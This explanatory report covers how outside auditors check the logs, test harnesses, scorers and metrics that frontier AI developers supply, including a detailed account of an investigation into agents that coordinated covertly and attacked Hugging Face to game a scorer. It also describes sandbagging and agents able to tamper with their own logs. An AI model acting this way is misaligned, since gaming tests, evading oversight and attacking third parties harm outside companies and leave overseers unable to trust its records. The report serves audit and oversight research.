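# How outside auditors check the logs, test software and metrics that frontier AI developers supply

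## What auditors receive from developers and what has to be checked

Frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and publish claims about what they found. Outside auditors, some of whom call themselves evaluators or assessors, check those claims.

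Most of the evidence comes from the company under audit. The developer runs the model, keeps the logs (the stored records of what a system did), sets up the test software and chooses what to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists material the company has provided, including early versions of models, selected results from its own tests and, for some testers, the model's written reasoning. An auditor who accepts such material without checking it presents the company's mistakes to the public as independent findings.

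The field is small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. SecureBio tests what models know about virology. Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models before release and has found safety problems that developers then fixed. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) works on what a proper audit of an AI company would involve.

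METR wrote in a public clarification that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, two models it had tested early on. Its staff had worked under non-disclosure agreements and could not tell outsiders what they found, and nobody had formally expected the findings to affect a release. They also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside checking with deep access to non-public information, and concludes that no such auditing existed as of December 2025. It does count METR's later review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of its four proposed levels of assurance. Three of the co-authors work at METR, so this judgement comes partly from METR's own staff.

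### From a model's behaviour to a safety claim

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. Company policy calls for stronger safeguards if the model succeeds at least 15% of the time. Staff choose 50 tasks, let the model try each one four times, and report a success rate of 12%, or 24 successes in 200 attempts. The case is hypothetical, but developers produce real figures the same way, and an error at any step can make the reported rate wrong without making it look unusual.

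The model makes its attempts inside a harness, the software that gives it tasks, tools and limits and collects its answers. If a network tool in the harness is broken on ten of the 50 tasks, the model cannot succeed on those tasks whatever its ability, and its 40 attempts at them are recorded as failures. Without these attempts, the success rate is 24 in 160, or 15%.

Each attempt produces a transcript, the log of one run with its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The storage system might drop every transcript above a certain size, and the harness might start a new attempt to replace each one. The folder would still hold the planned 200 files, but long transcripts may well come from the runs in which the model got furthest. If 20 runs disappeared this way and 13 of them were successes, the true tally would be 37 successes in 220 runs, or about 17%, rather than the 24 in 200, or 12%,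 found in the folder.

Next, the scorer, a part of the harness, marks each answer as a success or a failure. A scorer that looks for an exact string of characters will reject a correct answer that contains a stray full stop. Ten such rejections would hide a true success rate of 17%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which covers practice among the industry body's member developers, describes similar discoveries when outsiders rerun a company's tests: biased scoring methods, results that shift with small changes in the prompt, and effects from settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

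Developers also supply the metric definition, the rule that turns raw results into a reported number. It specifies what the developer counts, out of what total, and with what exclusions. The number can mislead even if no one has made a mistake. If the 24 successes in 200 attempts fall on 15 of the 50 tasks, the model succeeded in 12% of attempts but solved 30% of the tasks at least once. An attacker who can try each task four times cares about the 30%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "12%" can't tell which one it is.

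Last, the developer uses the number to support a claim, for instance that the model cannot do serious damage in a cyberattack. The model tested may differ from the one customers get, as happened with GPT-4. In a passage quoted by METR, OpenAI stated in GPT-4's system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model) that the outside testers never had the final version, which had a longer context length and in some cases solved problems better. The tasks may also fail to measure the ability that the claim is about. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of security puzzles called "capture the flag" exercises, and asks whether they test real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles.

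All the invented errors in this example make the model look safer than it is. Other errors can make it look more dangerous than it is, for example if a scorer accepts wrong answers or the solutions have leaked into the model's training data. An auditor who looks only for understated risk will miss these.

The logging system, the harness, the scorer and the metric are all instruments, in the sense that they turn a model's behaviour into evidence. Before relying on a number that came through them, an auditor needs answers to four questions:

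1. Is the record complete, so that everything that should be in it is in it?
2. Is the record authentic, so that it shows what happened and nobody has altered it?
3. Does the harness, with its scorer, measure what the developer says it measures?
4. Does the metric mean what readers take it to mean?

Completeness and authenticity are separate properties of a record, though they are easy to confuse. If an engineer tidies up the model's reasoning in all 200 transcripts before handing them over, the record is complete but no longer authentic. If 20 transcripts are missing and the other 180 are untouched, the record is authentic but incomplete.

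### The rule that financial auditors follow

Financial auditors have the same difficulty because they examine ledgers and sales reports that their clients produced. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires an auditor who wants to use information produced by the company to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls over its accuracy and completeness. (A control is a safeguard in the company's process, such as software that prevents a payment from being recorded without an approved invoice.) The auditor must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

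Many other countries base their auditing standards on International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500). Paragraph 9 of the Irish supervisor IAASA's version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), is close to the American rule but leaves more to judgement. It requires the auditor to evaluate whether the client's information is reliable enough, and to obtain evidence of its accuracy and completeness "as necessary in the circumstances".

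The choice between testing the information and testing the controls applies well to AI. To check the 12%, an auditor could test the information by comparing the 200 transcripts with another record of the runs, such as the bill for computing time. Or the auditor could test the controls by finding out how the logging system handles an oversized file, then feeding it one to confirm. Testing the information covers one set of results, whereas testing the controls gives some evidence about every result the system produced while it worked the same way. But a test of controls is only as reliable as the auditor's understanding of the system.

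Where the auditor should start also depends on whether the records might overstate something or leave it out. The UK regulator's edition of the accounting guidance, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500 (Updated January 2020)* (2020), gives the example of money that a company owes to suppliers. To check whether the company has overstated its debts, the auditor can start from the debts in the books. Debts that the company left out won't be there, so to check for understatement the auditor has to start from later payments, unpaid invoices or the suppliers' own statements. Similarly, reading the 200 stored transcripts will not reveal the 20 that the system dropped.

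The FRC guidance also explains why auditors should check that a list is complete before sampling from it. If an auditor samples payments to test whether they were authorised, gaps in the list of payments make the result less reliable, however carefully the sample was drawn. The same guidance warns that the performance measures managers use may be too imprecise to reveal a material error. A developer's dashboard that gives one average over 50 tasks has this fault, because it would not show that ten of the tasks had a broken tool.

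Several further rules in the accounting standards apply to AI evidence almost unchanged:

- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies or conversions. Under this PCAOB rule a transcript that the auditor's own computer recorded is better than an export from the developer.
- Asking the staff is not enough. PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient support for a conclusion about whether a control works. That bears directly on attestations, the formal statements in which a developer vouches for something that the auditor may have no means of checking.
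- Quantity does not make up for poor quality, as IAASA puts it in the guidance to ISA 500. Another 10,000 attempts in the harness with the broken tool would only make the wrong answer look more certain.
- An auditor cannot extend findings from hand-picked items to the whole, under the PCAOB rules on selection. If the developer sends over 30 interesting transcripts, they are evidence about those 30.

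The PCAOB distinguishes recalculation, which means checking the arithmetic, from reperformance, which means carrying out the procedure again. For an AI result, dividing 24 by 200 again would catch none of the errors described above, but rerunning the tasks or marking the answers again with a different scorer would catch some of them.

Auditing standards require less checking of authenticity. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, and requires extra work only when conditions suggest that a document may not be genuine or that someone has changed its terms without saying so. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has proposed stricter requirements in *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), which is open for comment until 15 December 2026. Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, which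 at present they need only consider, according to the summary in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standards board (AUASB). The draft names five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. It would also delete a phrase about accepting records and documents as genuine from a related standard, though auditors would still not need to consider the authenticity of every document. The proposals are not yet in force, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists the final standards as due in the last quarter of 2027.

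### Where the comparison with accounting is weak

A financial auditor checks a company's figures against a reporting framework that an outside body wrote, and that framework defines what counts as revenue. No outside body has settled how to define a success rate on cyberattack tasks, how many attempts the model should get or which tools it should have. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards as nascent. An auditor can therefore confirm that the 12% follows from the developer's definition and still leave the public with a false impression. AI auditors have to work out what the metrics mean in each audit, whereas accountants can largely rely on their reporting framework for this.

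The other weakness is that the system under audit may be able to alter the records of its own behavior. An AI agent in a test often has permission to run commands and write files, so it could change or delete the harness's logs if they are kept somewhere it can reach. Financial auditors do plan for dishonest clients, but they look for tampering by people, and their tests of controls depend on the control being separate from the thing it records, as a stock list is separate from the stock. With an AI agent, the auditor has to establish that separation first.

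A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI uses the word "sandbagging" for a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects an evaluation, and says that some cases may be visible only in the model's written reasoning. This faintly resembles a problem in accounting, where PCAOB cautions that people may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching. Sandbagging is harder to deal with because a test record can understate what the model can do even when the record is complete and authentic and the harness is working properly.

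Repeating a test is also a less conclusive check than re-adding a column of figures, because models give varying answers to the same prompt. If the 200 attempts are independent, chance alone gives the 12% result a standard error of up to about 2.3 percentage points. A rerun that came out at 10% or 14% would therefore not indicate an error in the original. That much noise is a concern when the company's threshold is 15%, only 3 points above the result.

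### Confirming a developer's result or producing a new one

How many of the developer's instruments an auditor has to check depends on the kind of assessment. The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments into three categories. In confirmation, the outsider checks whether the developer's own assessment was sound and whether the results support its conclusion. In robustness assessments, the outsider tests the same safety claims with methods of their own choosing, including deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider lends the developer expertise or extra staff, as when biosecurity specialists help design a test. Supplementation involves little auditing because its main purpose isn't to check a claim.

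Auditors can confirm results in several ways, which catch different errors. In replication testing, the auditor reruns the developer's evaluation with the same prompts and scoring. In the cyberattack example, this might expose the broken tool if the fault lay in the developer's computers and the auditor used others. It would not expose the faulty scorer, which would reject the same correct answers again. A methodology review examines the test's design without running it. A good reviewer would object to counting individual attempts when the threat is an attacker who can try several times, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such a review cannot catch errors that emerge only when the test runs. A holistic review follows the reasoning from the results to the safety claim, but it relies on documents that describe how things are meant to operate, and actual practice may differ.

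An auditor who uses a separate harness, scorer and metric avoids the developer's errors in all three but may introduce new ones. The auditor still gets the model from the developer, and normally has to accept that it is the same model the public will use. This is an inherited assumption, meaning something the conclusion depends on that the auditor accepted from the developer without an independent test. A new result also does not explain the old one. If the auditor's own tasks give 20% where the developer reported 12%, the tasks may simply be easier, so the difference alone does not show whether any of the developer's tools is faulty.

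The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below a danger threshold, while a model close to the threshold, for example one scoring 12% against a limit of 15%, might benefit from both confirmation and robustness work. In practice, the choice often depends on the resources available. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it ran further training to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. It asked outside assessors to review the methods and results rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to do so. The review lasted several weeks and led to changes in the final procedure. The assessors could find faults in the method from the records OpenAI chose to share, but they would have needed access to the systems those records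 came from to establish that no relevant test run was missing.

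## What auditors are allowed to see and run

The developer decides how much an auditor may see, usually in a contract that outsiders never read. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its replies. A few had more access, such as to the model's written reasoning or some internal documents. During 2026, some auditors got much deeper access, including raw records of a security incident and permission to work inside the companies.

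### Which checks each kind of access permits

The hypothetical developer's 12% success rate on cyberattack tasks could have been wrong because of a broken tool, 20 missing transcripts or an overly strict scorer. The table shows what an auditor could check with each kind of access, and what they would still have to trust the company about.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor still takes on trust |
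|---|---|---|
| Model queries only | Whether the model succeeds at the auditor's own tasks, with the auditor's own harness and scorer | That customers get the same model; how the developer arrived at 12% |
| Selected transcripts | Whether the tools worked and the scorer marked the answers correctly in those runs | That the other runs look similar |
| A whole dataset, with the query that selected it | The success rate, recounted under any definition; whether the query would miss relevant runs | That the storage system kept every run |
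| Source code and configuration | How the logging, harness and scorer ought to behave, such as a size limit on stored files | That the company ran this version of the code |
| Direct queries on company systems | Whether other records, such as computing bills, agree with the number of transcripts | That those other records are themselves sound |
| Staff interviews | Why the company made its choices, which faults it knows about, and which records exist | That staff remember correctly and feel free to talk |
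| The right to rerun experiments | Whether the result recurs, and whether it changes once someone repairs the tool or the scorer | That the model and settings are the same as before |

Query access is the easiest kind to grant because auditors can use much the same API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) as customers. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten business days of API access and used five tasks. It mainly examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR said it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

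Some developers also give auditors other material. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, its coding agent. Raw reasoning can reveal that a model has recognised a test when its final answers might not. The guide makes it less likely that a poor set-up will lower the model's performance, but an auditor who follows it also adopts some of the developer's choices. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, published in May. Those answers are attestations, and an auditor who can only query the model cannot check their claims about the company's internal affairs.

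Internal documents let an auditor test the argument behind a safety claim. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing materials are probably the best evidence, because nobody wrote them for the auditor. METR (2026) later reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and wording of a staff survey.

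Access to private documents can also show auditors how much a company simplified for the public. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up that AI gave its research below a factor of two, but readers could not tell how far below. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was only just under two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated from it that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

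Auditors can learn more by combining different kinds of access. Suppose an engineer at the invented company mentions in an interview that the storage system struggles with large files. The auditor can then confirm a size limit in the source code, see from the computing bills that there were 220 runs instead of 200, and rerun the affected tasks to estimate how often the model succeeds in long runs. An auditor with only one of these sources would have an unproven suspicion or an unexplained anomaly.

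### AVERI's four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), meant to show how much confidence an audit can support. They describe their cost estimates, given below, as loose and very uncertain.

An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about one system. It takes between a few weeks and a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor has "black-box" access, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but can't see its inner workings. The company also shares the model's written reasoning, lets the auditor switch off the model's safety filters, and provides limited internal information and written statements on matters such as training. The auditor mostly accepts these statements without checking them. An AAL-1 audit can reveal a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not a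 gap between the company's documents and its practice, a system that the company never mentioned, or deliberate concealment.

An AAL-2 audit lasts months or longer, covers the company's wider practices, and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor gets "grey-box" access, a partial view of the model's internals, along with samples of training and testing logs and records of the company's computing use and decisions. The auditor also interviews staff in several departments, repeats some of the company's tests, and checks that the audited model is the one in use. The conclusions depend mainly on this direct evidence, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. In the 12% example, an AAL-2 auditor could discover the missing runs from the computing records if the sample included that test.

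At AAL-3 the auditor has "white-box" access, a full view of every model, and may examine any system, process or decision over several years. Logs carry cryptographic evidence of their origin, and automated monitoring runs continuously. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The auditor still has to assume that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor involved is honest and competent.

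AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and should work even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat. It adds tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, checks on the computing hardware, unannounced inspections, and several audit teams that share no dependencies. Auditors would take very little on trust at this level, though a completely new method of evasion could still succeed. An audit at either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

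Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Real engagements don't match a single level well, because each level combines several conditions. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days on the company's premises, much less time than an AAL-1 audit would take, but they read raw transcripts and questioned the researchers involved, which is closer to AAL-2. In such cases, a list of what the auditors saw is more useful to readers than a level number.

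### The conditions of the Hugging Face investigation

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

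This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and was on contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening for a planned two days. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August, after they noted gaps in the data.

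The agreement listed seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded everything else, including the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

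OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI has also described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromising more of its own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could not investigate either, so their report describes the attack in detail but does not establish whether it was part of a wider pattern.

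The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI staff extracted it. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI added a set of 1,196, some of them duplicates of the first set, which it found with a simple search for the message board's address. It is much easier for an outsider to judge what this simple search would miss than what the first search would. Over the three visits the investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

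METR took no payment, but it accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 of them, largely to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. OpenAI raised METR's limit for this from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so permission to read them all would have been of little use without enough computing power.

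The most serious restriction was that the investigators could not query the internal research model behind most of the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of this model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from giving the model the same test without the impossible tasks to see whether it still tried to cheat. They could not learn this from the transcripts, which only recorded what the agents did under one set of conditions.

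### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators, auditors who work inside a company, as a first step. Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and close to employee-level access.

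METR was the only organisation in the third tier at the time of the announcement. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

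Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's design) even from METR. Without customer data, the evaluators can't read the conversations in which customers had problems and have to rely on what Anthropic's own monitoring detected. Without the architecture, they may be unable to test claims that depend on it, such as claims about how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. It also regards details about training and computing power as trade secrets. To limit leaks further, it doesn't let even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects see the six evaluators' work.

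Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. The small number of evaluators is another weakness, and would remain one even if Anthropic lifted every exclusion. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. They would have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports as fast as an entire company produces them, while also designing their own tests.

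An earlier METR project at Anthropic shows how access to unreleased models can change an auditor's findings. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. Using the company's own index of benchmark results, METR arrived at 1.9, and said its figure was higher because it included unreleased models. An auditor who saw only released models would have had little reason to doubt the 1.7. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the public can't repeat the calculation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating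 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the project as separate from the embedded evaluators.

### OpenAI's scoped pilots

In a pilot of embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors the company's agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and lent them devices that never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for the company and published a broad summary in October, one of the first public results of embedded work. OpenAI told them it had since repaired the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, so the public has only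 OpenAI's attestation.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each with its own scope:

- Apollo Research will test four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Its six-person team has four months and can query intermediate versions of models and read training data, reasoning and rewards, the scores that steer a model during training.
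- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. It can sample versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and sets its own priorities within it. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training, and look for gaps in them.
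- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this arrangement looks like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation, so it should count for little as a check on OpenAI's claims.

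The terms for Apollo are the most detailed of the four. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. An outside auditor will find it hard to tell which reason led OpenAI to withhold something, because the same document can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it may suggest others.

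Critics say that this falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees tell auditors what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims being tested.

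Ahmad may well be right about the four claims in Apollo's pilot, since training data and rewards are more direct evidence than anything on Slack. But an auditor with a fixed list of claims is unlikely to find a problem outside it. Such problems tend to surface in internal messages and unplanned conversations.

### The dispute over staff contact with auditors

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking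 too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in their open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It has not published details of the breach, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

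KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. That effect could damage an audit even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an auditor will probably say less, and the auditor cannot know what they left out. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its relationship with METR. METR is one of the four organisations in the November agreements, so this has not happened.

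### What the law and the White House Accord add

Most of the access described so far depends on the company's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US government. The accord is voluntary, so it gives auditors no enforceable right to raw records. OpenAI says its November pilots support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

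Courts can compel a company to produce records. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, saying that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Any records produced in such a lawsuit go to the parties, and an auditor sees only those made public.

In the European Union, the AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 91 allows it to request documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether a company is complying. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company that refuses. Neither article mentions logs, although a request for information could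 presumably cover them. An expert appointed by the Commission may benefit from these powers, but the two articles give an auditor under contract with the developer no right to raw records.

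## How auditors test whether logs are complete

Auditors cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete, because nothing in it shows that an entry is missing. In the cyberattack example, an auditor who read every file, checked every date and recounted every success in the folder of 200 transcripts would get the same results whether or not the storage system had lost another 20.

To find missing entries, the auditor can draw a random sample from a second record of the same activity and look for each item in the log. Suppose the company's job scheduler, the program that assigns runs to computers, kept its own list of all 220 runs. A random sample of 50 runs from that list would include four or five of the missing ones on average, with a less than 1% chance of including none.

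Sampling from the log itself can reveal false entries but not missing runs, because the auditor draws only from transcripts that are in the log. For example, the auditor could pick 50 transcripts from the folder and look each one up in the scheduler's list. A transcript with no match may be a false entry.

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the Hugging Face incident, had an AI model extract the most important messages from the agents' transcripts to study what the agents wrote to each other. This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the message board held, probably in large part because it included posts that agents had tried and failed to make. The investigators acknowledge that this dataset could not have revealed a missing transcript, because it was built from the transcripts they had. They checked for missing transcripts using a sample of only 100 messages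 from the board.

### Tracing messages to the agents that wrote them

The agents posted messages by creating directories in the shared package store, using the text of each message as the directory's name. The store therefore kept each message, while the agent's transcript recorded the command that created it. OpenAI copied the store's contents on 20 July and gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries, which contained roughly 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files split into pieces. These entries were a useful second record because a fault in the system that saved transcripts would not normally have affected them.

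The first 285 or so transcripts came in two batches, about 80 at the start of the first visit and about 200 more before it ended. OpenAI had found them by searching for indicators such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, its internal infrastructure or the vulnerabilities used in the attack. This search could miss any agents that attacked in a way nobody had yet identified, because OpenAI would have had no search term for it.

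On their second visit, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, leaving out files. They judged from context that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They searched the roughly 285 transcripts for the writer of each of these messages and found three.

OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and found six of the 15. The method can mislead because it counts a message as missing whenever the search fails, even if the searcher overlooked the right line in the transcript. Overlooked matches make a log seem less complete than it is, and false matches have the opposite effect.

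OpenAI also repeated the test on a larger sample of 2,000 messages. It narrowed them to about 300 that very clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of those to a transcript in the set. Because the search missed some matches, OpenAI estimated that the true coverage was roughly 30%. On that estimate, about 70% of the messages about the attack came from agents whose activity the investigators could not read.

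A description of OpenAI's search would not have revealed this. The indicators included the message board's address, so an outsider might have expected the search to catch nearly every agent that used the board. An auditor who receives selected transcripts should ask how the developer chose them, but should also test whether the selection is complete.

The measurement may also have helped the investigators get more data. On 3 August they had proposed that OpenAI share a broader collection. OpenAI preferred to keep using the existing transcripts and have the report describe their limits, saying that reconstructing the full record would take substantial extra time. On 12 August it sent its own estimate of 30% and invited the investigators back to analyse a more complete set.

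The new set came from a simpler search. It covered transcripts of ExploitGym runs by two models, dated 7 to 13 July, and selected every one that contained the board's address followed by "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier transcripts, the investigators now had about 1,300.

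The investigators used the additional transcripts to correct some mistakes. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually meant an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

### Coverage by author and coverage by action

The investigators then repeated the test with 100 messages from 7 to 13 July. They had AI agents trace the messages and told them to try other methods if the initial search failed. For 93 of the messages, the search found the exact action that wrote them. For six more, it found an agent in the set that had written the message or started a script that posted it, but not the action itself. One message had no identifiable author.

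The partial matches show how a log can contain the right agents and still be incomplete. Three messages appeared on the board after the transcript of the agent that probably wrote them had ended, one of them half an hour later and another about three and a half hours later. Two more, both written by the same agent, came from a period that a container reset had erased. The reset returned the agent's container, the isolated software environment in which it works, and its memory to an earlier state. The agent later found the two messages on the board and wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

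The published breakdown lists two further partial matches where the text implies only one, so its rows add up to 101 messages. Correcting the error would change the results by about one message, whichever figure is wrong.

This test led the investigators to believe that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, but that their data captured only "a bit over 90%" of it. The higher figure includes every message whose author has a transcript in the dataset, even if that transcript breaks off early, while the lower figure includes only activity that the transcripts recorded.

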